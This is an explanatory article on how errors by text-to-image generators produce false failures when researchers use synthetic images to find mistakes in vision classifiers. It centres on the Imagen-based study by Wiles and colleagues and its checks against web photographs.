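# Image generator errors as a confound in finding vision-model failures with synthetic images

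## How an image generator can produce a false failure

A vision model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and returns an answer about it. An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, while a vision-language model answers a question about the image in words. Developers usually test these models on photographs that people have labelled. The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known collection for classifiers, covers 1,000 classes, from Persian cats to saltshakers. Photographs with reliable labels are slow and costly to collect, and any fixed set of them can miss a weakness that shows only in unusual scenes.

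From about 2022, researchers began to look for vision-model failures with text-to-image generators, which draw pictures from written descriptions. A generator can supply thousands of pictures of a scene that no test set contains, and the description is treated as the correct answer. But the description only gives what the picture should show. If the vision model's answer differs from it, the vision model may have misread the picture, or the generator may have drawn the wrong thing. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated paintings with their prompts using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. A poor score could result from an error by either model. To find out which, they used surveys in which people had judged how closely the paintings followed their prompts.

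### From prompt to mined failure

A search for failures starts with a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", which contains the intended label. The generator makes a batch of images from the prompt, and the model under test, here a classifier, labels each one. A program counts an image as a mined failure if the classifier's label differs from the intended label. The failure is true if the image does show a fly, because the classifier is then wrong. Otherwise the generator made the error, and the failure is false.

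The fly prompt comes from Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, who searched for failures of ImageNet classifiers with Google's generator Imagen. Their pipeline has a second round. A captioning model describes an image that the classifier got wrong, the description goes back to the generator as a longer prompt, and the tester checks whether the longer prompt produces failures more often than the plain one. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer to image x, y for the intended label and z for the caption. The aim is then to find a z for which

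P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

Both probabilities concern images that really have the label y. Nobody can sample from all such images, so Wiles and colleagues substitute the generator's output, which introduces false failures.

*Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) describes another pipeline, which alternates between generating images, running the classifier and selecting which attributes to vary next, because generating every combination of attributes would take too much computation. Older software-testing tools start from a seed, an image that the classifier labels correctly, and alter it until the classifier's answer changes. These tools face the oracle problem, which is that the correct output for a new input is unknown until someone works it out. Riccio and Tonella (2022)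 point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that the tools get round this by assuming that a small alteration doesn't change the seed's correct label. Using a prompt as an answer key relies on a similar assumption, that the generated image matches the prompt.

Most current image generators use diffusion architectures, according to the review *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). During training, images are gradually turned into pure noise, and the model learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt to guide each step. Different starting noise produces a different image, so one prompt can produce any number of images. A generator's prompt adherence is how faithfully its images match its prompts.

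Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, has a guidance scale that sets how closely images follow the prompt. According to *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a high value keeps images close to the prompt but makes them more alike and sometimes worse in quality, while a low value gives more varied images that follow the prompt less closely. Both extremes are a problem for testers, because images that follow the prompt loosely may not match the intended label, and images that are too alike may leave out hard cases.

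### Depiction errors, artifacts and drift

The most obvious problem is a depiction error, where the generator omits or misdraws something in the prompt. Wiles and colleagues show an image generated from a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon beside it. The image contains the lemon but no saltshaker, so the pipeline marks a classifier wrong if it correctly answers "lemon".

If a prompt asks for three red cups and the generator draws four, a vision-language model that correctly counts four will fail the test. Some prompts invite such mismatches because they are ambiguous. "Walking stick" can mean a cane or an insect, and *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reworded the prompts for 105 ImageNet classes to deal with this kind of ambiguity. Other prompts are clear but hard to draw. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, 2025) uses a catalogue of 27 ways in which generators depart from a prompt, and notes that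 they often miss the requested number of objects in a given colour. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses six types, including counting, negation and binding an attribute to the right object.

An image can differ from its caption and still have a correct label. If the generator had drawn the saltshaker but left out the lemon, a classifier that missed the saltshaker would have made a real mistake, but the caption would have explained it wrongly because the image contained no lemon.

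Artifacts are rendering defects. *Explainable Synthetic Image Detection through Diffusion Timestep Ensembling* (2025) sorts them into categories such as inconsistent shadows, bad anatomy, warped objects and unreadable text. Suppose a prompt for a bicycle produces an image in which the spokes merge into a mesh. Anyone would call it a bicycle, but the classifier labels it "chainlink fence". This is a true failure, because the image does show a bicycle. However, no photographed bicycle has spokes like that, so a developer who fixed the fault would be fixing something that users never encounter.

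People do not reliably notice such defects. In an experiment with 50,444 participants, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura, 2025) found that how well people tell generated images from photographs depends on the type of artifact, the complexity of the scene and how long they see the image. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), which tests vision-language models by editing images in compressed form, notes that compressing and reconstructing a photograph can change colours, counts or text even without an edit. It therefore compares each edited image with a reconstruction of the unedited photograph, so that both have been through the same process.

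Distribution drift concerns the whole set of images, and each picture in it may be faultless. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 of Imagen's crayfish and found that 9% of the images contained a blue one. In nature about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. A model's overall failure rate is a weighted average, the sum of pₖ·eₖ over all kinds of image k, where pₖ is the share of images of that kind and eₖ the model's error rate on them. Imagine a classifier that misreads every blue crayfish and no other. On the generated images it would fail 9% of the time, and on crayfish at their natural frequency 0.01% of the time. Every one of the mined failures would be true, and the rate would be too high by a factor of 900. (Photographs probably contain more blue crayfish than rivers do, since people photograph oddities. The proper comparison is with the pictures that the model will meet in use, which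 is a harder figure to get.)

A generator that produces some kinds of picture more often than others can also hide failures. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, failed on 0.11% of the Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish that Wiles and colleagues generated from a plain prompt. It failed on 16%, 8% and 18% of ImageNet's own test photographs of these classes. They tentatively suggest that the generator produces more canonical and conservative pictures. If it seldom produces a cat half hidden behind a curtain, the classifier has few chances to fail on one. ImageNet's training set contains a picture of a lawnmower falling from the sky, and they doubt that a plain prompt for a lawnmower would produce such a scene.

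Manually checking each mined failure against its intended label removes images that don't show the labeled object. Images with artifacts or drift remain, and detecting them requires photographs.

### Validity, label preservation and realism

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it some label from the task's domain. Label preservation is stricter, because people must assign the intended label. Maryam and colleagues illustrate the difference with three images for which a handwritten-digit classifier missed the expected answer. One is plainly a 9, as intended, so the classifier is wrong. Another is a legible digit that no longer matches the expected label, so the classifier may well be right. The third is invalid because it is not a digit. In Riccio and Tonella's study, only 9% of the valid house-number images from one tool kept their label.

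Realism is separate from validity and from having the correct label. A digitally altered dog may look unreal but still be recognisable as an animal, which makes it a valid input for an animal classifier, while a perfect photograph of a car is not. A flawless picture of a cat generated from a prompt for a dog is realistic and valid but has the wrong label. Software that checks whether an image resembles the training data does not help much. Maryam and colleagues left such validators out of their study because they do not check whether the label is preserved.

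Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, further divide realism into the realism of a single image and the realism of the distribution. They trained classifiers only on images from thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on photographs. The newer generators followed prompts better, but when the prompts were plain class names, classifiers trained on their images did worse on photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to a collapse towards a narrow, attractive range of images. They also reason that the generated classes are too neatly separated if a classifier trained on photographs and tested on generated images does much better than one trained on generated images and tested on photographs. They studied generated images as training data, but images of this kind would also make an easy test.

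### How many mined failures are false

Let g be the share of generated images that do not show the intended label, h the chance that the pipeline flags such an image, and e the model's error rate on images that do show it. Out of N images, g·N lack the label, and the pipeline flags g·h·N of these, all of them false failures. The other (1 − g)·N images show the label, and the model gets (1 − g)·e·N of them wrong, all of them true failures. The false share of the mined failures is therefore

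g·h / (g·h + (1 − g)·e).

In an invented case, a generator misdraws 200 of 10,000 images (g = 2%), and the pipeline flags 180 of those as model failures (h = 0.9). The model gets 98 of the 9,800 good images wrong (e = 1%), so 180 of the 278 mined failures, or 65%, are false. With a weaker model that gets 10% of the good images wrong, there are still 180 false failures but 980 true ones, and the false share drops to about 16%.

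The confound grows as the model under test improves. With this generator, false failures outnumber true ones once e falls below about 1.8%. The chance h probably rises too. It is below 1 because a model sometimes returns the intended label for an image that lacks the intended object, for example "saltshaker" for a lemon on a laid table, where saltshakers usually stand. The pipeline counts that answer as correct. A model with better vision makes fewer such mistakes, so more of the generator's errors are counted as its failures.

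A better generator can offset this if g falls about as fast as e. Halving both in the example leaves 90 false failures and about 50 true ones, so close to 65% of the failures are still false. The results of Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest that newer generators do lower g, at least as measured by prompt-following scores, though some of that gain may come with more drift.

The observed flag rate equals g·h + (1 − g)·e. Neither term can be negative, so g·h cannot exceed the flag rate. Wiles and colleagues generated about 9.1 million images for the plain Persian cat prompt, with the failure rate of 0.11% given above. Misdrawn cats that the pipeline flagged therefore made up at most 0.11% of the images, and if h was near 0.9, g was no higher than about 0.12%. This is good evidence about the generator on that prompt, but it doesn't make the mined failures any less doubtful, because all of the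 flagged images could be false failures.

The ceiling also applies to only one prompt at a time. Suppose a plain prompt has g = 0.2%, h = 0.9 and e = 1%, for a flag rate of about 1.2%. The tester then adds a caption with a second object and a spatial relation. If g rises to 5% and the other two values stay the same, the flag rate rises to about 5.5%. The caption now meets the pipeline's inequality for a discovered weakness, even though the model's error rate has not changed. Wiles and colleagues warn that generation mistakes get worse when a prompt has several objects in complex relations. Generating more images does not solve the problem. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) reports that generators continue to cover only parts of a prompt as the number of samples grows. A larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated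 rate.

### Which images people check

In the first invented case, a person who inspected a random sample of all the generated images would find that about 98% match their intended labels. Only 35% of the mined failures would match, because the pipeline flags 90% of the misdrawn images but only 1% of the good ones.

A human validation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images it covers. Wiles and colleagues report that the generator drew the wrong object in 1.45% of all images generated from unambiguous prompts, which is an estimate of g. With h at 0.9, this rate implies that 12% of the mined failures are false if the classifier's error rate is 10%, and 93% if it is 0.1%. Having people label the mined failures would measure the false share directly. In the example with 278 mined failures, labeling a random 100 would give the false share to within about eight percentage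 points.

Riccio and Tonella, like Maryam and colleagues, report validity as a share of all misclassified images but label preservation as a share of only the valid ones. If 80% of the mined failures are valid and half of those keep their label, 40% of the mined failures are true failures, but a reader who sees only the label-preservation figure will think it is 50%.

Duan and colleagues call a generated input a "candidate" when the model's output falls outside the reference answers, and a "confirmed failure" only after a check that the expected answer still holds and the output is wrong. Their judge, itself a vision-language model, confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 candidates. In 14.8%, the correct answer had changed along with the input, and another 2.1% were invalid or undecided. In the remaining 1.4%, the model's output was correct but missing from the answer key, as with synonyms. People who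 relabelled samples of the confirmed failures agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them. VLTest alters questions as well as images, and the judge confirmed more of the candidates in which only the image was altered, from 86.3% to 91.6% depending on the task and the model. All these rates are shares of candidates or confirmed failures, so they exclude altered inputs that the models answered as expected.

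## ImageNet classifier failures mined with Imagen and checked on web photographs

Wiles and two colleagues at DeepMind posted their study in August 2022 and revised it in May 2023. They audited Imagen's output, repeated part of the search with two other generators and checked whether the failures also occurred on photographs from Google Image Search. They do not report how many of the mined failures people confirmed, so readers have to use these checks to estimate how many might be false.

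### How the search arrives at a caption

The pipeline builds its first prompt from a class name and a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. It uses a lenient failure test, counting an image as a failure only if none of the classifier's three most likely labels is the intended label or shares its WordNet parent.

Flamingo generates the captions. A typical caption describes the fly as "on a yellow flower" in front of a green background. After comparing failure rates, the pipeline shortens the best captions by trying each sentence alone and dropping adjectives, which leaves "it is on a flower".

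Some failures are lost when images are captioned and regenerated. In one example, the classifier labelled a crayfish "chainlink fence". Flamingo's caption included the animal's orange colour and two antennae, but too few other details for Imagen to recreate the picture.

The captioning step also has a weakness that matters more for false failures. The pipeline forces Flamingo to begin each caption with the original prompt, so the intended label stays in the caption even if the generator drew something else. Suppose Imagen, prompted for a fly, draws a bee on a flower. The classifier answers "bee", the pipeline flags the image, and the caption describes a fly on a flower. Imagen may well draw more bees from that caption. The second round can therefore amplify a generator's error just as it amplifies a classifier's, and both raise the failure rate.

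### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

For their main experiment, Wiles and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They picked three labels arbitrarily and, for each label, chose by hand one wrong answer to look for. They generated images from each prompt until the classifier had given that wrong answer 20 times.

| Intended label and wrong answer | Prompt | Images generated | Any failure | This wrong answer |
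|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | plain | 9.1 million | 0.11% | 0.00022% |
| | "the background is green" | 625,000 | 0.64% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, "bee" | plain | 1.4 million | 0.48% | 0.0014% |
| | "it is on a flower" | 2,800 | 4.11% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | plain | 4.3 million | 0.93% | 0.00047% |
| | "it is in a net" | 1,200 | 6.31% | 1.73% |

The flower made the answer "bee" 497 times as frequent, and the net made "chainlink fence" 3,721 times as frequent. These multiples are imprecise. Each rate rests on about 20 images, so chance alone could move the ratio of two rates by a factor of nearly two in either direction. Even the low end for the flower, about a 270-fold increase, would be very large. The researchers also ran the fly and crayfish comparisons ten more times, counting only the classifier's top answer. The captions gave average rates of 0.58% for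 the fly and 2.09% for the crayfish, the plain prompts gave 0.00% for both, and both p-values were well below 0.001.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 relies too heavily on the flower as a cue, and that it cannot determine whether the crayfish or the net is the main subject. The captions do have an effect, but the p-values would be just as small if the flower had changed what Imagen drew. Photographs on the web probably show bees on flowers far more often than flies on flowers. Both models learned from photographs, so the same association could push the classifier towards answering "bee" and the generator towards drawing one.

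The automatic search missed a better caption for the Persian cat. Most failures on the plain prompt (87.3%) were cats labelled "lynx". When the researchers tried "it is walking in the snow" themselves, the rate of "snow leopard" labels rose to 0.016%, five times the rate for the green background, and the overall failure rate reached 8.15%. The search depends on which scenes appear in images from the plain prompt, so it is unlikely to produce a caption for a scene that rarely appears there.

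### What the audit of 2,000 images can show

Wiles and colleagues generated ten images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of these 2,000 images, 79 (3.95%) did not show the intended class. In 29 of those (1.45% of the total), the object also came from the wrong WordNet family, as when a prompt for an ocarina produced a maraca. Only one class, porcupine, was systematically wrong. The researchers conclude that the generator is generally reliable.

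The lower figure applies to this pipeline, which ignores confusions within a family. It is reasonably precise as an average, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 2%, but it is a poor guide to any one class. If the true error rate for a class is p, the chance of ten correct images in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% only when p reaches about 26%, so ten correct images cannot exclude an error rate of 25%. A class that Imagen draws incorrectly 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of showing no errors in the audit.

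Imagen's error rates clearly differ between classes, so the average is not accurate for either Persian cats or porcupines. The bound on g·h puts the error rate for plain Persian cats near 0.1% at most, while the rate for porcupines must be very high.

The audit also covered class prompts, whereas the discoveries come from captions that add nets, flowers and hands. One such caption produced the picture of a lemon without its saltshaker. Nobody measured how often Imagen drew the wrong object from the mined captions.

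Generator errors matter here because the mined failure rates are small. In a larger search, Wiles and colleagues found captions for 36 further pairs of an intended label and a wrong answer, this time counting an image as a failure if the classifier's top answer was wrong and outside the family. The classifier gave the wrong answer on fewer than 1% of images for nine of the 36 captions, and on fewer than 1.45% for 15. A generator error rate no higher than the audit's average could account for any of these 15 if the misdrawn objects resembled the wrong answer. Such a resemblance is more plausible for a snail labelled "hermit crab" or a flamingo labelled "pelican" than for a banana labelled "toucan".

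The bound on g·h also applies to a single wrong answer. If b is the share of "fly on a flower" images in which Imagen drew a bee, and the classifier labels 90% of those bees correctly, then 0.9·b cannot exceed 0.72%, so b is at most 0.8%. An error rate of 0.8%, or one image in 125, is low for a generator but would be enough to produce the entire result.

### Better classifiers as a check on the generator

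A further experiment nearly settles the question for the fly. Wiles and colleagues repeated the comparison with two Vision Transformers, a newer type of classifier that does much better on ImageNet. When the prompt included the flower, the ViT-B/32 labelled 0.023% of the images "bee" and the ViT-B/8 only 0.0027%, against 0.72% for the ResNet-50. They present the difference as a strength of the newer models.

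The ViT-B/8 results also put a much tighter upper bound on Imagen's error rate. If Imagen draws a bee by mistake, a better classifier should label the picture "bee" at least as often as a weaker one. Even if the ViT-B/8 labeled only half of these pictures "bee", Imagen drew bees in about 0.005% of the images. Those pictures would account for less than 1% of the ResNet-50's "bee" answers.

This argument has a gap because the failure test is lenient. The pipeline does not flag a bee when "fly" is among the classifier's three most likely labels. But for misdrawn bees to explain even half of the ResNet-50's answers, the ViT-B/8 would have to include "fly" in its top three for more than 99% of those bees. Insects that Imagen drew as part fly and part bee are a more likely problem, since two classifiers can reasonably disagree about them. Still, most of the fly failures are probably true failures.

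The crayfish and the Persian cat were not checked in the same way. A rougher comparison exists for two large sets of mined failures. To build them, the researchers captioned the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, real photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and generated up to a thousand images per caption. They kept 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 9,536 that a Vision Transformer misclassified. Another ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of the first set, and another Vision Transformer failed on 77% of the second.

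Wiles and colleagues regard this transfer as a sign that the failures are general, but false failures transfer too, because every good classifier will fail to find a mushroom in an image that doesn't contain one. Images on which another classifier succeeds are more informative. The best classifier here, a ViT-B/8 with extra training on a larger collection, missed the intended label on 34% of the first set and 44% of the second, although it misses only 4% on ImageNet. If it would miss the label on 90% of images that don't show the labelled object, at most 38% of the first set and 49% of the second are false failures. The true shares could be much lower, and these upper limits depend on how the sets were put together. The 2022 version of the paper had a set of 28,180 images on which a ResNet-50 failed. Vision Transformers failed on only about 19% of them, which would put the upper limit near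 21%.

In the revised paper, the researchers also look for causes in the training data. For a generated mushroom that a Vision Transformer labelled "snail", the ten most similar ImageNet training images all showed snails, surrounded by human skin and grass. The researchers infer that the classifier associates a hand in the picture with snails. This is plausible for their example because the image does show a mushroom. But the method cannot rule out generator error in general, because if the generator had drawn a snail by mistake, the most similar training images would also show snails.

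### The envelope with a red dot

The highest rate among the 36 pairs was for images of an envelope. The ResNet-50 labelled 1.04% of them "ping-pong ball" when they were generated from the plain prompt, and 75% when "It is white and has a red dot on it" was added.

The bound on g·h is almost useless here, since it allows Imagen to have drawn balls in up to 83% of the images. There are reasons to suspect that it drew at least some. "Envelope" can mean a balloon's gas bag or a paper cover for a letter, and the WordNet category in the prompt, "instrumentality", does not indicate which is meant. The added sentence gives a colour and a mark but doesn't mention shape or paper. It also came from Flamingo's caption for an earlier failure, which had to include the word "envelope". If that earlier image showed a white ball with a red logo, Flamingo would be expected to caption it this way.

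A white envelope with a red seal would fit the caption equally well, and classifiers do make strange mistakes. Wiles and colleagues print an example for each pair and leave the interpretation to the reader. If they stopped after about 20 wrong answers, as in the main experiment, the 75% comes from fewer than thirty images, which someone could have labelled in a few minutes.

Two other pairs reach 41.67%: a "white and fluffy" feather boa labelled "maltese dog", and a lighter with a flame labelled "candle". The generator could easily make similar mistakes, drawing a dog instead of the boa or a candle instead of the lighter. The researchers list the boa under "hallucinations", meaning hallucinations by the classifier.

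### Replacing Imagen with other generators

To rule out artifacts of one generator, Wiles and colleagues made 30 images per prompt with OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and with Stable Diffusion. With DALL·E 2, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from none to nine when the prompt included the flower, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four when it included the net. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from one to two for the fly and from four to 16 for the crayfish.

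Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the caption makes no difference. That probability is about 0.002 for the DALL·E 2 flies and for the Stable Diffusion crayfish. It is 0.11 for the DALL·E 2 crayfish, and the Stable Diffusion flies, with one failure against two, provide no evidence. So each failure recurred convincingly with one of the two replacement generators.

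The classifier correctly labelled 18 of DALL·E 2's 30 plain flies, a failure rate of 40%. The 2022 version of the paper compares this with Imagen's 0.48% and suggests that DALL·E 2's images may be of lower quality or less canonical. The revised version drops the comparison, and the two rates seem to come from different tests. An Imagen image counts as a failure only if the top three labels are all wrong. The DALL·E 2 results appear to use only the top label, because the researchers report that four crayfish images were "classified as" a fence but that the fence appeared ten times in the top three. Some of the 12 missed flies would probably have passed the top-three test. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 40% and 0.48%, so DALL·E 2's flies were probably also harder to classify or worse drawn.

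The flower result raises a similar doubt. The same classifier labelled nine of the 30 DALL·E 2 images as bees, about 40 times the 0.72% rate for Imagen's images. Some of the excess may come from the different test, but the rest must come from the images, because DALL·E 2 drew either flies that look more like bees or actual bees.

Swapping generators can rule out errors peculiar to Imagen, such as a texture that only its images have, but not errors that generators share. Marcus's post *Image generation* shows four attempts by Imagen and four by another model at "a horse riding an astronaut", and all eight failed. Generators trained on similar captioned pictures can develop the same tendencies, and one could be drawing a bee when a prompt mentions an insect and a flower. The Vision Transformer results are evidence that Imagen does not do this, but no such comparison exists for DALL·E 2.

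### Thirty photographs per query

Photographs avoid depiction errors. Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", and for each query took 30 images that contained the right animal. The number of flies labelled "bee" rose from zero to two when the query mentioned a flower, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero to four when it mentioned a net. They conclude that the failures "even extend to real photographs".

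Neither increase is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.49 for the fly and 0.11 for the crayfish). With 30 photographs per query and no errors on the plain query, the other query would need six errors for p to fall below 0.05. Six errors would be likely only at a failure rate of about 20% or more. The mined rates were 0.72% and 1.73%, so the test had almost no chance of confirming failures that rare.

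Six errors are more than the mined rates predict. At those rates, 30 photographs of flies on flowers should produce 0.2 "bee" answers, and 30 of crayfish in nets about 0.5 "fence" answers. Pooling the two comparisons gives six errors in 60 against none in 60, with a p-value of about 0.03. The errors are modest evidence that the failures are real, and they suggest that the failures are more frequent on photographs than on Imagen's pictures.

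The check would have to be much larger to have an 80% chance of a significant result. It would need about 1,100 photographs per query for the fly and 460 for the crayfish, assuming the plain query gives no errors and the captioned query gives errors at the mined rate. Google may not have that many relevant pictures of crayfish in nets.

### Six failures that recurred among 36

In a larger check in the revised paper, Wiles and colleagues automatically downloaded the first 100 Google Image Search results for each prompt in the 36 further pairs and ran five pretrained ResNet-50s on them. Six pairs gave a rate above zero.

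| Intended label and wrong answer | Addition to the prompt | Generated images, plain and with addition | Photographs, plain | Photographs, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, "hummingbird" | flying | 0.0032%, 7.35% | 1.10% ± 1.10 | 10.31% ± 3.85 |
| African chameleon, "agama" | holding a stick, orange and white | 0.15%, 1.01% | 1.70% ± 0.59 | 4.35% ± 0.77 |
| Scorpion, "crayfish" | on a person's hand | 0.0042%, 0.13% | 0.21% ± 0.46 | 0.67% ± 1.01 |
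| Lighthouse, "submarine" | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041%, 12.5% | 0.38% ± 0.85 | 2.68% ± 0.56 |
| Jeep, "snowplow" | parked in the snow | 0.30%, 17.86% | 5.84% ± 1.23 | 21.89% ± 4.30 |
| Lighter, "candle" | with a flame | 5.37%, 41.67% | 0.65% ± 0.96 | 2.63% ± 1.86 |

All six rates went up with the addition, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. The figures after the plus-or-minus signs are standard deviations across the five classifiers, which all labelled the same photographs. They do not measure how much the rates would change with a different hundred photographs, and that uncertainty is larger for most of the pairs. If the rates are treated as counts out of 100, the robin goes from one error to about ten (p ≈ 0.01) and the jeep from about six to 22 (p ≈ 0.002). The other four increases are individually too small to distinguish from chance. A single error by one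 of the five classifiers would produce the scorpion's plain rate of 0.21%.

The robin and the jeep are therefore the best candidates for failures found with Imagen and confirmed on photographs. Their rates on photographs are also close to their rates on generated images. The lighter's rate is 41.67% on generated images but 2.63% on photographs with a flame. Either Imagen drew some candles, or it drew lighters that look more like candles than real lighters do.

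The web photographs can also be mislabelled, because a search engine can return the wrong picture just as a generator can draw one. The researchers required the right animal to be present in the 30-image check, but they describe no such requirement for the automatic downloads. A search for a jeep in the snow might well find jeeps fitted with snowplows, and a classifier that labels such a photograph "snowplow" has not made a clear mistake. An interview in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023) gives some support for the jeep result. It describes a later search for systematic errors in which a classifier often labelled an orange minivan in a snowy scene "snowplow", even though the minivan was seen from the rear and looked nothing like one.

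### What zero errors in a hundred photographs means

For the remaining 30 pairs, none of the five classifiers ever gave the wrong answer, with or without the addition. Wiles and colleagues write that this is "presumably because there were not enough images". They say their method has the advantage of not depending on pictures existing on the web.

They have a point about any one rare failure. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, so zero errors in 100 photographs are compatible with any rate up to about 3%. The ResNet-50 labelled a snail on a grey road "hermit crab" in 0.10% of the generated images. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing even one error would require about 3,000 photographs.

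Of the 30 pairs, 18 had mined rates below 3%, so finding no errors for any single one of them is weak evidence. The combined result is stronger evidence, because the 18 captioned searches should have turned up about 21 wrong answers in 1,800 photographs if photographs produced errors at the mined rates, and they turned up none.

The other 12 pairs had mined rates above 3%, so a hundred photographs should usually have been enough to show at least one error. The most extreme case is the envelope with the red dot, which had a 75% failure rate. At that rate, zero errors are plausible only if fewer than about four of the hundred photographs matched the caption. That could have happened if the search engine ignored the red dot and returned ordinary envelopes.

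That explanation is less plausible for the feather boa, because a search for a feather boa should find feather boas. The classifier labeled 4.59% of Imagen's feather boas "maltese dog" from the plain prompt, which did not include "white and fluffy". At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in a hundred photographs is less than 1%, yet none were found. The mined rates for all 30 plain prompts add up to about 14 expected errors, but again none were observed.

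Part of the gap may come from the classifiers, since the researchers mined these failures on one ResNet-50 but ran the photograph check on five with different random starting points, so quirks of the first network could have disappeared. The rest has to come from the images. For some of the 30 pairs, Imagen must have drawn the wrong object, or drawn the right one in a way seldom seen in photographs. Without labels for the mined images, there is no way to tell which of these happened.

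Gao (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, avoids this step by searching real images from the start.

### Easier pictures overall, with some odd ones

Most of the specific confusions did not recur on photographs, but the classifier made far more errors on photographs overall. On ImageNet's test photographs of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, the ResNet-50 failed between 17 and 145 times as often as on Imagen's plain images. A low failure rate found by mining with Imagen is therefore not evidence that the classifier handles a class well.

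The classifier labelled none of those test photographs "snow leopard", "bee" or "chainlink fence". ImageNet usually has 50 test photographs per class, so by the rule of three, seeing no such errors is still consistent with error rates up to about 6%. The mined failures occur at rates well below that.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers chose their pairs from the classifier's mistakes on generated images, which show some kinds of scene too often and others almost never. Imagen's surplus of blue crayfish shows how far the proportions can shift. A confusion that depends on an overrepresented kind of picture will look common in the search and rare on the web. A generated image can also fail to look like a photograph. Wiles and colleagues show an example of a ladybug in a plastic bag, for which the prompt began with "a realistic photograph".

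To measure this drift they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through a recognition network, summarises each set's features by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Identical distributions score zero on this measure. Compared with ImageNet's test photographs, the generated images that fooled the ResNet-50 scored 48.3, those that fooled the Vision Transformer scored 53.9, and ImageNet-A's real photographs scored 56.6. The researchers stress that their generated images are closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-A's photographs are. The Kernel Inception Distance, a related measure, gives the same order.

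ImageNet-A is a lenient standard, however, because its makers deliberately collected unusual images. ImageNet's own training photographs have an FID of 2.3. Some of the distance must also come from the choice of classes, since ImageNet-A and the captions derived from it cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. FID also ignores labels, so the score would not change if every picture of a bee in the generated set were labeled "fly".

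Wiles and colleagues also tried to fix the Vision Transformer by adding 80% of the images that had fooled it to its training data. Accuracy on the other 20% rose from 5.60% to 88.11%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.57% to 82.11%. The gain shows that the classifier can learn a pattern in the labels, but not that the labels are right. A generator that regularly draws a white ball for "envelope" also produces a learnable pattern, and images from the same caption may have ended up on both sides of the split. The researchers did not test the retrained model on photographs of the scenes that had fooled it, such as a mushroom in someone's hand.

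## Searching a generator for misclassified images, with people checking the labels

Wiles and colleagues varied the prompt and generated images until they found failures, which sometimes took millions of attempts. Software-testing researchers more often fix the intended label and steer the generator towards an image the classifier gets wrong. This kind of search can find a failure from nearly every starting image, often within a few hundred attempts. In several of these studies, people also labelled the mined failures, a step missing from the Imagen study.

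### How a search through latent space works

An image generator turns a latent vector, a list of numbers, into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, this vector is the starting noise, and it has 16,384 entries in the version that Maryam and colleagues tested. Similar vectors usually produce similar pictures. A small change to the vector might tilt a teddy bear's head or darken the room behind it, which a program could hardly do by altering pixels one at a time.

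Maryam and colleagues use the same search for every generator. It starts from a seed, here a latent vector whose image the classifier labels as intended. The program makes 25 mutants of the seed by adding random noise:

z′ = z + δ·ε

Here z is the seed's vector, ε is a vector of standard normal random numbers, and δ sets the size of the step. The generator draws each mutant, and the program scores the resulting picture x with a fitness function:

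fitness(x) = σ_y(x) − max σ_i(x), taken over all labels i ≠ y

The term σ_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in the intended label y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitness is this confidence minus the classifier's highest confidence in any other label. If the intended label is "teddy bear" and the classifier gives it 0.90 and its next choice 0.06, the fitness is 0.84. A negative fitness means that the classifier gave another label a higher confidence than the intended one.

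In each round, the program keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness, splices pairs of them at a random point, adds new noise and generates images from the results. δ doubles after each round in which the best fitness does not improve, and returns to its initial value once it does. The search ends at the first negative fitness or after 250 rounds. To avoid unrealistic images, the program also keeps each entry of the vector within the range observed during the generator's training.

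### Why the search can succeed by changing the object

The fitness function depends only on the classifier's confidence. That confidence may be low for a teddy bear in odd lighting because the classifier handles such lighting badly. It will also be low for a teddy bear whose ears and snout have melted into a cushion, but then the classifier is right to be less confident. The program keeps both images and builds the next round from them.

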